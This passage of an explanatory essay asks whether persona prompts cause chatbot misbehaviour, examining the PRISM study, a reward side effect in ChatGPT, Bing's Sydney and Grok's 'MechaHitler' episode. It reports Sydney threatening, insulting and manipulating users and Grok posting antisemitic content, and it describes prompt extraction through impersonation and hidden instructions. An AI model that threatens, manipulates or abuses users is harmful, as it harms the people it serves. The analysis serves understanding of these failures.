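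Since personas help with some tasks and hurt others, Hu and colleagues built a system called PRISM that uses them selectively. It works in roughly this way:

1. The model writes questions suited to each persona and answers them with and without the persona.
2. It compares the two answers twice, swapping their order. The persona wins only if the model prefers its answer both times.
3. The researchers train a small add-on to the model to imitate the winning answers without the persona prompt.
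4. They train a switch that reads each new question and turns the add-on on or off.

In Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM's switch turned on the add-on for about 6% of knowledge questions and about three quarters of harmful requests. The general knowledge score stayed at 71.7%. The refusal rate on JailbreakBench rose to 62.0%, but it rose less than half as much as when the persona was written in the prompt. PRISM therefore avoids most of the drawbacks of a persona but also loses much of the benefit.

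### The word "intelligent"

None of these experiments tests "intelligent" on its own. The nearest substitutes are expert roles and descriptions of high openness. Expert roles lowered accuracy. High openness made language less toxic in the HEXACO study but raised the unsafe-response rate in all four models that Li and colleagues compared. "Intelligent" is one of many adjectives for openness, so its separate effect is unknown.

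Nardo's suggestion that modest praise helps and extravagant praise hurts also remains untested. The long expert descriptions did more damage to general knowledge than the short ones, but they were both more flattering and much longer, so length may explain the difference. The safety monitor's effect also grew with length. A better experiment would keep the prompt to one sentence and vary only the description, from "ordinary" to "intelligent" to "the most intelligent being in history".

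### Side effects of ChatGPT's Nerdy setting

Controlled comparisons of this kind can miss a side effect that training has already spread through the whole model. For example, the Nerdy reward encouraged the model to mention goblins and gremlins, and during training these mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI explains that some of the model's replies later became training examples, which strengthened the habit further.

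Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raised the share of replies mentioning a goblin from 1% to 4% under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.1% to 0.4% without it. An experimenter who compared replies with and without the prompt would find the same tenfold difference before or after training. To detect the fourfold rise in both cases, the experimenter would also have to test an older version of the model.

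OpenAI found the habit almost by accident. After GPT-5.1 came out, users complained that the chatbot was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to include them in the investigation, which showed that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company also added an instruction to its coding tool's prompt to avoid mentioning the creatures.

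A reward for a warm or enthusiastic setting could spread flattery to the default persona by the same route, though OpenAI doesn't report that this has happened. Flattery would be harder to find than mentions of goblins, because there is no single word to search for.

### Threats and abuse

The unrequested harms in these controlled experiments were wrong answers, agreement with false beliefs and, in the study by Li and colleagues, a somewhat greater willingness to help with harmful requests. None of the experiments showed pleasant words alone producing threats or abuse. In the one experiment here that scored abusive language directly, cheerful and agreeable descriptions reduced it.

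That is decent evidence against frequent hostility, but not against rare hostility. Most of the tests consisted of a single question and answer, whereas Microsoft's Sydney became hostile during conversations. The samples were also small for detecting rare behavior. If a chatbot makes threats with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Ruling out a rate of one threat per 10,000 conversations would therefore take about 30,000 conversations without a threat, and a popular chatbot has far more conversations than that in a day.

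## Two deployed cases: Bing's Sydney and Grok

Chatbots with many users can show rare behaviour that small experiments miss, and two of them became hostile in public. In February 2023, Microsoft gave testers a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing, and within days it was insulting and threatening some of them. In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X. In both cases, outsiders could read at least part of the text that described the chatbot's character.

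### What Bing Chat did

The programmer Simon Willison (2023) collected several early conversations in *Bing*. In one, on 12 February, a user asked where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. Bing replied that the film wasn't out yet, because it was treating the year as 2022. When the user corrected it several times, Bing suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, then called the user "wrong, confused, and rude". It finally offered a choice between apologising, changing the subject and starting a new conversation "with a better attitude". Many of Bing's messages ended with a smiling emoji.

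Two days later the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose talked to the chatbot for about two hours. He told The Ringer in *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023) that the conversation took place on Valentine's Day night. In his New York Times article *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), he wrote that the chatbot described fantasies of hacking computers and spreading misinformation, said it loved him, and urged him to leave his wife. It called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal codename for it.

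Bing made its best-known threat to Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had published the chatbot's instructions. He asked what Bing knew about him, and whether protecting its rules was more important than not harming him. Bing searched the web for his name, called him a potential threat and said its rules were more important. It added that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first" and that it would report him to the authorities if he hacked it again. *Sydney Bing Wikipedia Article* records another threat, to the philosopher Seth Lazar.

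People shared these conversations because they were alarming, so they don't show how often Bing was hostile. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, reported that 71% of the ratings users gave Bing's answers were positive.

### The leaked prompt

Users soon got the chatbot to print what looked like its system prompt. Kevin Liu did it first, and Willison (2023) posted an extract of his result on 9 February. Von Hagen got a fuller version by claiming to be a developer at OpenAI, whose model Bing used. According to the text, Sydney's replies should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", and its reasoning should be "rigorous, intelligent and defensible". Sydney should also avoid being vague or controversial, keep its codename secret, and refuse requests to show or change its rules because they are "confidential and permanent".

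None of these trait words describes a hostile character. One of them is "intelligent", and "positive" and "entertaining" together are close in meaning to "bubbly". If the prompt is genuine, Bing is therefore the most prominent possible example of a harmless description producing a harmful character.

Some people doubted that the leaked instructions were genuine. A model asked for its instructions can invent plausible ones, and the writer Gwern Branwen at first called the leaks fake, partly because some versions described abilities the chatbot could not have had. Other users replied that they had extracted the same text many times, and that it changed when Microsoft updated Bing. Microsoft settled part of the dispute when, according to BGR, it confirmed that the rules were real and called them "part of an evolving list of controls".

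The leaked prompt may still have been incomplete. Branwen came to accept that some of it was real, but argued that it left out major parts, including example conversations that a Microsoft manager had mentioned. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, adding five short dialogues after a persona description changed some models' behaviour far more than most single adjectives did. If Microsoft's prompt contained sample conversations with a chatty, emotional Sydney, those could have set its character, with the adjectives having little effect.

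### The trait words and the name

Willison suggested that the line asking for entertaining and engaging replies might explain Bing's strangeness. The inference account gives this some support, because entertaining characters in fiction quarrel, confess secrets and fall in love. The chatbot also used the prompt's vocabulary while it was being unpleasant, telling the user in the *Avatar* argument that it had been "helpful, informative, and engaging".

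But that sentence shows only that the words affected how the chatbot described itself. If they had caused the hostility, similar words should cause it in other products, yet operators commonly ask for engaging or enthusiastic chatbots without getting threats. The hostile replies also contradicted much of the description, which asked for positive replies and warned against controversial ones. In the controlled experiments, cheerful descriptions made language less abusive.

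Branwen thought that the chatbot's training was probably the main cause of its behavior, but suggested that the name might matter too. To Branwen, "Sydney" evoked young, upper-class women, the film *Mean Girls*, passive aggression and manipulation. This suggestion extends the inference account from adjectives to names. If it is right, the same prompt with another name would produce a different temperament. Roose's impression of a moody teenager trapped in a search engine fits the idea, although learning the name may influence a human reader in the same way. In the *Avatar* argument, however, the chatbot called itself Bing throughout. Nobody has published a comparison between names on the original system.

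### Guarding the rules and reading about itself

The instruction to keep Sydney's rules secret explains some of the hostility much better than the adjectives do. If that instruction was the cause, Sydney should become defensive when users ask about its prompt, and should use the prompt's wording when it does. The reply to von Hagen fits both predictions. Sydney called the rules "confidential and permanent", then went through the prompt's safety section almost item by item, from adding a disclaimer to refusing creative work for politicians.

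Bing's web searches probably made this worse. Pages that a chatbot retrieves become part of the text it continues, just as the system prompt does. By mid-February, a search for Bing Chat could return articles about people tricking it into revealing its secrets. On 13 February a Reddit user reported that the chatbot became very hostile when asked to look up articles about Liu's attack. According to *Sydney Bing Wikipedia Article*, the news site Ars Technica then independently confirmed the behaviour. Von Hagen's question also triggered a search, and the reply mentioned his recent posts about the leak. When another user gave Bing a link to Willison's article, it replied that Willison had made up the conversations.

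These two explanations are hard to separate because articles about the leak describe someone breaking the rules that the chatbot's prompt required it to protect. Testing the chatbot with the same articles but without the secrecy rule in its prompt would have separated them. Neither explains the chatbot's quarrel about what year it was or its declaration of love.

### Missing feedback training

Willison noted that ChatGPT, public since the end of November 2022, had produced nothing like Bing's range of strange replies. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on people's rankings of answers, as it had with InstructGPT. Willison suspected that Microsoft had skipped this step and relied on the prompt. Branwen independently proposed that Microsoft had left out this training and had trained a new OpenAI model on sample dialogues, perhaps drawing on its experience with chatbots like Xiaoice.

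A model trained this way should talk like people chatting online, with emoji, hurt feelings and arguments that nobody will drop. That describes the *Avatar* conversation well. It should also be easier to push out of its usual character. In the terms of the inference account, feedback training raises the prior probability of the Assistant persona. Suppose a user's accusation fits a quarrelsome character ten times better than it fits the Assistant. If the quarrelsome character starts at 0.1%, the accusation raises it to only about 1%. If it starts at 10%, the same accusation raises it to 53%. (The figures are invented.)

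Some outside evidence supports this explanation. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the chatbot without more training, because it might give inaccurate or bizarre answers. Branwen later considered the hypothesis confirmed. The comparison with ChatGPT is still imperfect, since ChatGPT used a different model and prompt and couldn't search the web.

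An older conversation helps narrow down the causes. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. Gupta wrote that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney became rude after being compared to a robot named Sofia, and that when Gupta threatened to report it, Sydney replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "alone and powerless". *Fortune*, which published Mollman's article, couldn't verify the replies, but Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature codenamed Sydney in India since late 2020, using earlier models.

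If the replies are genuine, the hostility didn't require articles about the February leak, because none existed yet. The name, the prompt and Microsoft's way of training dialogue systems remain possible causes, though the prompt's wording in November is unknown. The newest OpenAI model is less likely to be the whole explanation, because Microsoft said the earlier models were different.

### Long conversations

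Microsoft attributed the behavior to long conversations. It wrote in a blog post that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not match the intended tone. The company said this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the user's tone.

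Roose's conversation seems to fit. In the transcript reproduced in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023), the chatbot starts out cheerful and says it doesn't wish to change any of its rules. Its first dark reply, about being tired of its rules and wanting to be free, answers Roose's sixteenth message. Roose had just introduced the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds their darkest traits, and in this message he told the chatbot to describe its own and to be "as unfiltered as possible". It agreed, adding that this was "not the real me". Counting messages alone would wrongly attribute the reply to the conversation's length rather than to Roose's request.

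This also weakens the transcript as evidence for the Waluigi effect. A cheerful, rule-abiding character turned into one that wanted to break its rules, but only after a user asked for the character's opposite. McGregor compares the chatbot to an improvising actor, who accepts whatever a partner proposes and adds to it.

The declaration of love is harder to explain as something Roose asked for, since he wrote that it came "out of nowhere". Fortune (2023) reports that the chatbot first told him its name was Sydney, which it called a secret it had told nobody. Roose had already guessed the name in his third message. Confessions like this are common in love stories, so the model may have been continuing an intimate conversation the way such stories usually go.

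Other incidents came much earlier in a conversation. Bing apparently threatened von Hagen in reply to his opening message. In the excerpts from the *Avatar* conversation, after about eight messages, Bing accused the user of wasting its time. The user had contradicted it but hadn't been abusive, so the model was not simply copying the user's tone.

By 17 February Microsoft had limited conversations to five exchanges and made the chatbot decline to talk about itself. Willison thought this should reduce the threats, and suggested that in long conversations the original rules might have moved out of the text the model could read. If so, the model could no longer read the trait words when it behaved worst, and they could have contributed only through the earlier replies they had shaped. Microsoft introduced both restrictions together, so we can't tell from the outcome whether length or subject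 mattered more.

The lack of feedback training is the most plausible main cause, because it explains why the same chatbot could respond badly to ordinary disagreement, questions about rules and emotional talk. The secrecy rule and the search results help explain whom it threatened, and Roose's questions explain much of what it told him. The adjectives may have made its replies more dramatic, but the evidence that they made it hostile is weak.

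### What the name "Sydney" evokes now

Nobody can now run the obvious test, which is to remove the adjectives from Bing's prompt and repeat the conversations, because the versions of the model that Microsoft used are no longer available. Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, did the next best thing and gave the prompt to newer models. They used 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent company Alphabet, DeepSeek and Meta, each with three settings:

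- The default persona, with no system prompt.
- "Classic Sydney", with the original Bing prompt as it leaked.
- "Memetic Sydney", with a system prompt that reads only "You are Sydney".

Every model wrote fairy tales about pairs of animals. Each tale had to be a hidden metaphor for one of six topics, such as the coexistence of humans and AI or the model's own situation. There were 21 pairs of animals and 4,536 texts in total.

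All the models wrote shorter texts under the original prompt, Classic Sydney, and some refused requests. Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of its 126 requests and GPT-4o refused 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was Claude, not Sydney, but still wrote the stories. This is mild evidence against blaming the trait words for Sydney's behavior, since the same adjectives did not recreate the original character in models with better post-training. But a request for a children's story is unlikely to provoke threats, and Milička and Bednářová did not measure hostility.

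The name alone had at least one visible effect on the models' writing style. The original Sydney often repeated a sentence with small changes, as in its complaints to the *Avatar* user about being a good chatbot. Milička and Bednářová found the same habit in stories by Memetic Sydney, even from large recent models. In one story by Claude Sonnet 4.5, two animals each confess their weaknesses in a string of short, parallel sentences. The prompt did not mention style, so the habit probably comes from text about Sydney that spread through newspapers, blogs and social media after February 2023 and became training data for later models.

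The study gives examples of this habit rather than a count, and language models tend to write parallel sentences anyway, so the size of the effect is unknown. The study also does not establish whether either version of Sydney shows more will of its own than the default persona. Still, "Sydney" now refers to a particular character, much as "Muhammad Ali" does, so it is too late to test Branwen's suggestion on current models. Any hostility might come from the name's later fame instead of its associations in 2022.

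### Grok in July 2025

Unlike Microsoft with Bing, xAI has said which lines in Grok's prompt caused the trouble. Grok answers questions in private chats and on X, where people tag its account in public threads. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that in May 2025 xAI promised to publish its system prompts, after what it called an unauthorised change made Grok post about "white genocide". The public could therefore follow some of the later changes as they happened.

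In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" in an answer about political violence, and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it. On the evening of 6 July, xAI added new lines to the published prompt. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* quotes one that told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as long as they were "well substantiated", a condition quoted by TechYes.

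On 8 July, Grok began posting antisemitic remarks. It repeated insinuations about people with Jewish surnames and praised Hitler. It also published violent sexual fantasies about a named user. When someone asked whether it would rather be called MechaHitler or GigaJew, it chose MechaHitler. Understanding AI reports that this reply attracted attention and Grok then used the name in other conversations. When users objected, Grok defended itself with phrases such as "truth ain't always comfy", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

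xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims from the published prompt that evening. It also deleted posts and announced a step to block hate speech before Grok posted. Its fuller explanation, which came on 12 July, blamed a different text. According to the copy of the statement in *Groks instructies*, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally added a set of old instructions. One described Grok as a "maximally based and truth seeking AI". ("Based" is internet slang for holding unpopular opinions without apology, and it is especially common on the right.)

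To find out which instructions mattered, xAI ran *ablations*, meaning that it took parts of the prompt away and checked whether the behaviour changed. Willison (2025) reproduces the result. The company identified three lines, which told Grok to do the following:

- Speak bluntly, without worrying about offending "politically correct" people.
- Pick up the tone and context of the post being answered, and match them in the reply.
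- Reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

xAI stated that these lines sometimes led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech. The Blaze's *Grok issues a formal apology* quotes the company's claims that the update was active for 16 hours, that the problem had nothing to do with the underlying language model, and that xAI had since removed the old code.

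### Competing causes of Grok's posts

An ablation is the right kind of test, and it is more than anyone has published about Bing. But the statement includes no numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether removing the first line alone would have stopped the posts. xAI also had an interest in finding that the instructions were at fault, because a few stray instructions are easier to fix and less embarrassing than a badly trained model.

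In *No, Grok, No*, Zvi Mowshowitz suspected that Grok had been retrained. He was confident that adding the published line about political incorrectness to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. Musk had hinted in his posts at fine-tuning, which can cause emergent misalignment. Mowshowitz also quoted an observer who had noticed a larger change to the prompt two days earlier, which removed warnings to be careful with posts on X and web search results.

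He was writing before xAI disclosed the old instructions, so his argument does not count against the company's later account. If anything, both suggest that the published line was not enough. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that xAI restored a prompt allowing politically incorrect answers on 15 July, and doesn't mention a second MechaHitler incident. In this case, publishing the prompt drew attention to what was probably the wrong text.

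If retraining had caused the bad behaviour, Grok should have behaved badly wherever people used it, but the private version seems to have stayed normal. This favours xAI's explanation, provided both versions ran on the same model, which outsiders couldn't check. The end of the bad behaviour is poor evidence for either explanation, because xAI changed several things at once and temporarily limited the public account to image replies.

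The other main possible cause is the posts Grok was answering. They explain why the public account went wrong while the private one didn't, and they fit its behaviour on the day. Grok was inconsistent at first, praising Hitler when users baited it and then condemning him when they followed up. As its worst replies spread, Grok had more posts like them to read on X. Users could also put invisible instructions in their messages, so a screenshot may not show everything Grok was responding to.

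This explanation complements xAI's. Two of the three lines concern how to respond to other people's posts, and an instruction to reflect a thread's tone does little harm when the thread is polite. The bluntness line probably removed a restraint on Grok, and the content came from the threads. Training may have determined how easily that restraint could be removed.

The evidence is firmer that Grok's prompts changed the substance of its political answers. *New York Times* reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's programming interface, using system prompts from different dates. With the 11 July prompt, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, though its answers on subjects such as abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A version of Grok without the editorial instructions was much more neutral. The reporters asked survey questions rather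 than recreating hostile threads, so their results can't show what made Grok praise Hitler.

The episode also gave Grok an online reputation that its web searches could find, as the leak had done for Bing. When users asked a later model, Grok 4, for its surname, it searched the web because it had none. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the search found the MechaHitler meme. xAI changed the prompt again so that replies would not depend on what earlier versions of Grok had said.

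### Permission to offend

Grok's prompt, unlike Bing's, gave it permission to offend people, so offensiveness was close to a stated trait and the operator could have expected some of it. The prompt did not mention admiration for Hitler, but under the inference account, that might follow from the traits it did list. People who describe themselves online as "based" and unafraid to offend the politically correct include many ordinary conservatives but also a good number of extremists. The prompt didn't specify which of them the model should resemble, so that may have depended on the threads on X.

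Bing's adjectives gave no such permission, and other factors explain its hostility better. Both prompts did contain the word "engaging", which Willison blamed for Bing's behaviour in 2023. Two years later, xAI ran tests and singled out a line in Grok's prompt containing the same word. That line also told Grok to reply like a human, so "engaging" may not have been the cause. An operator could check by deleting only that word from a prompt and having simulated users start the same arguments with both versions.
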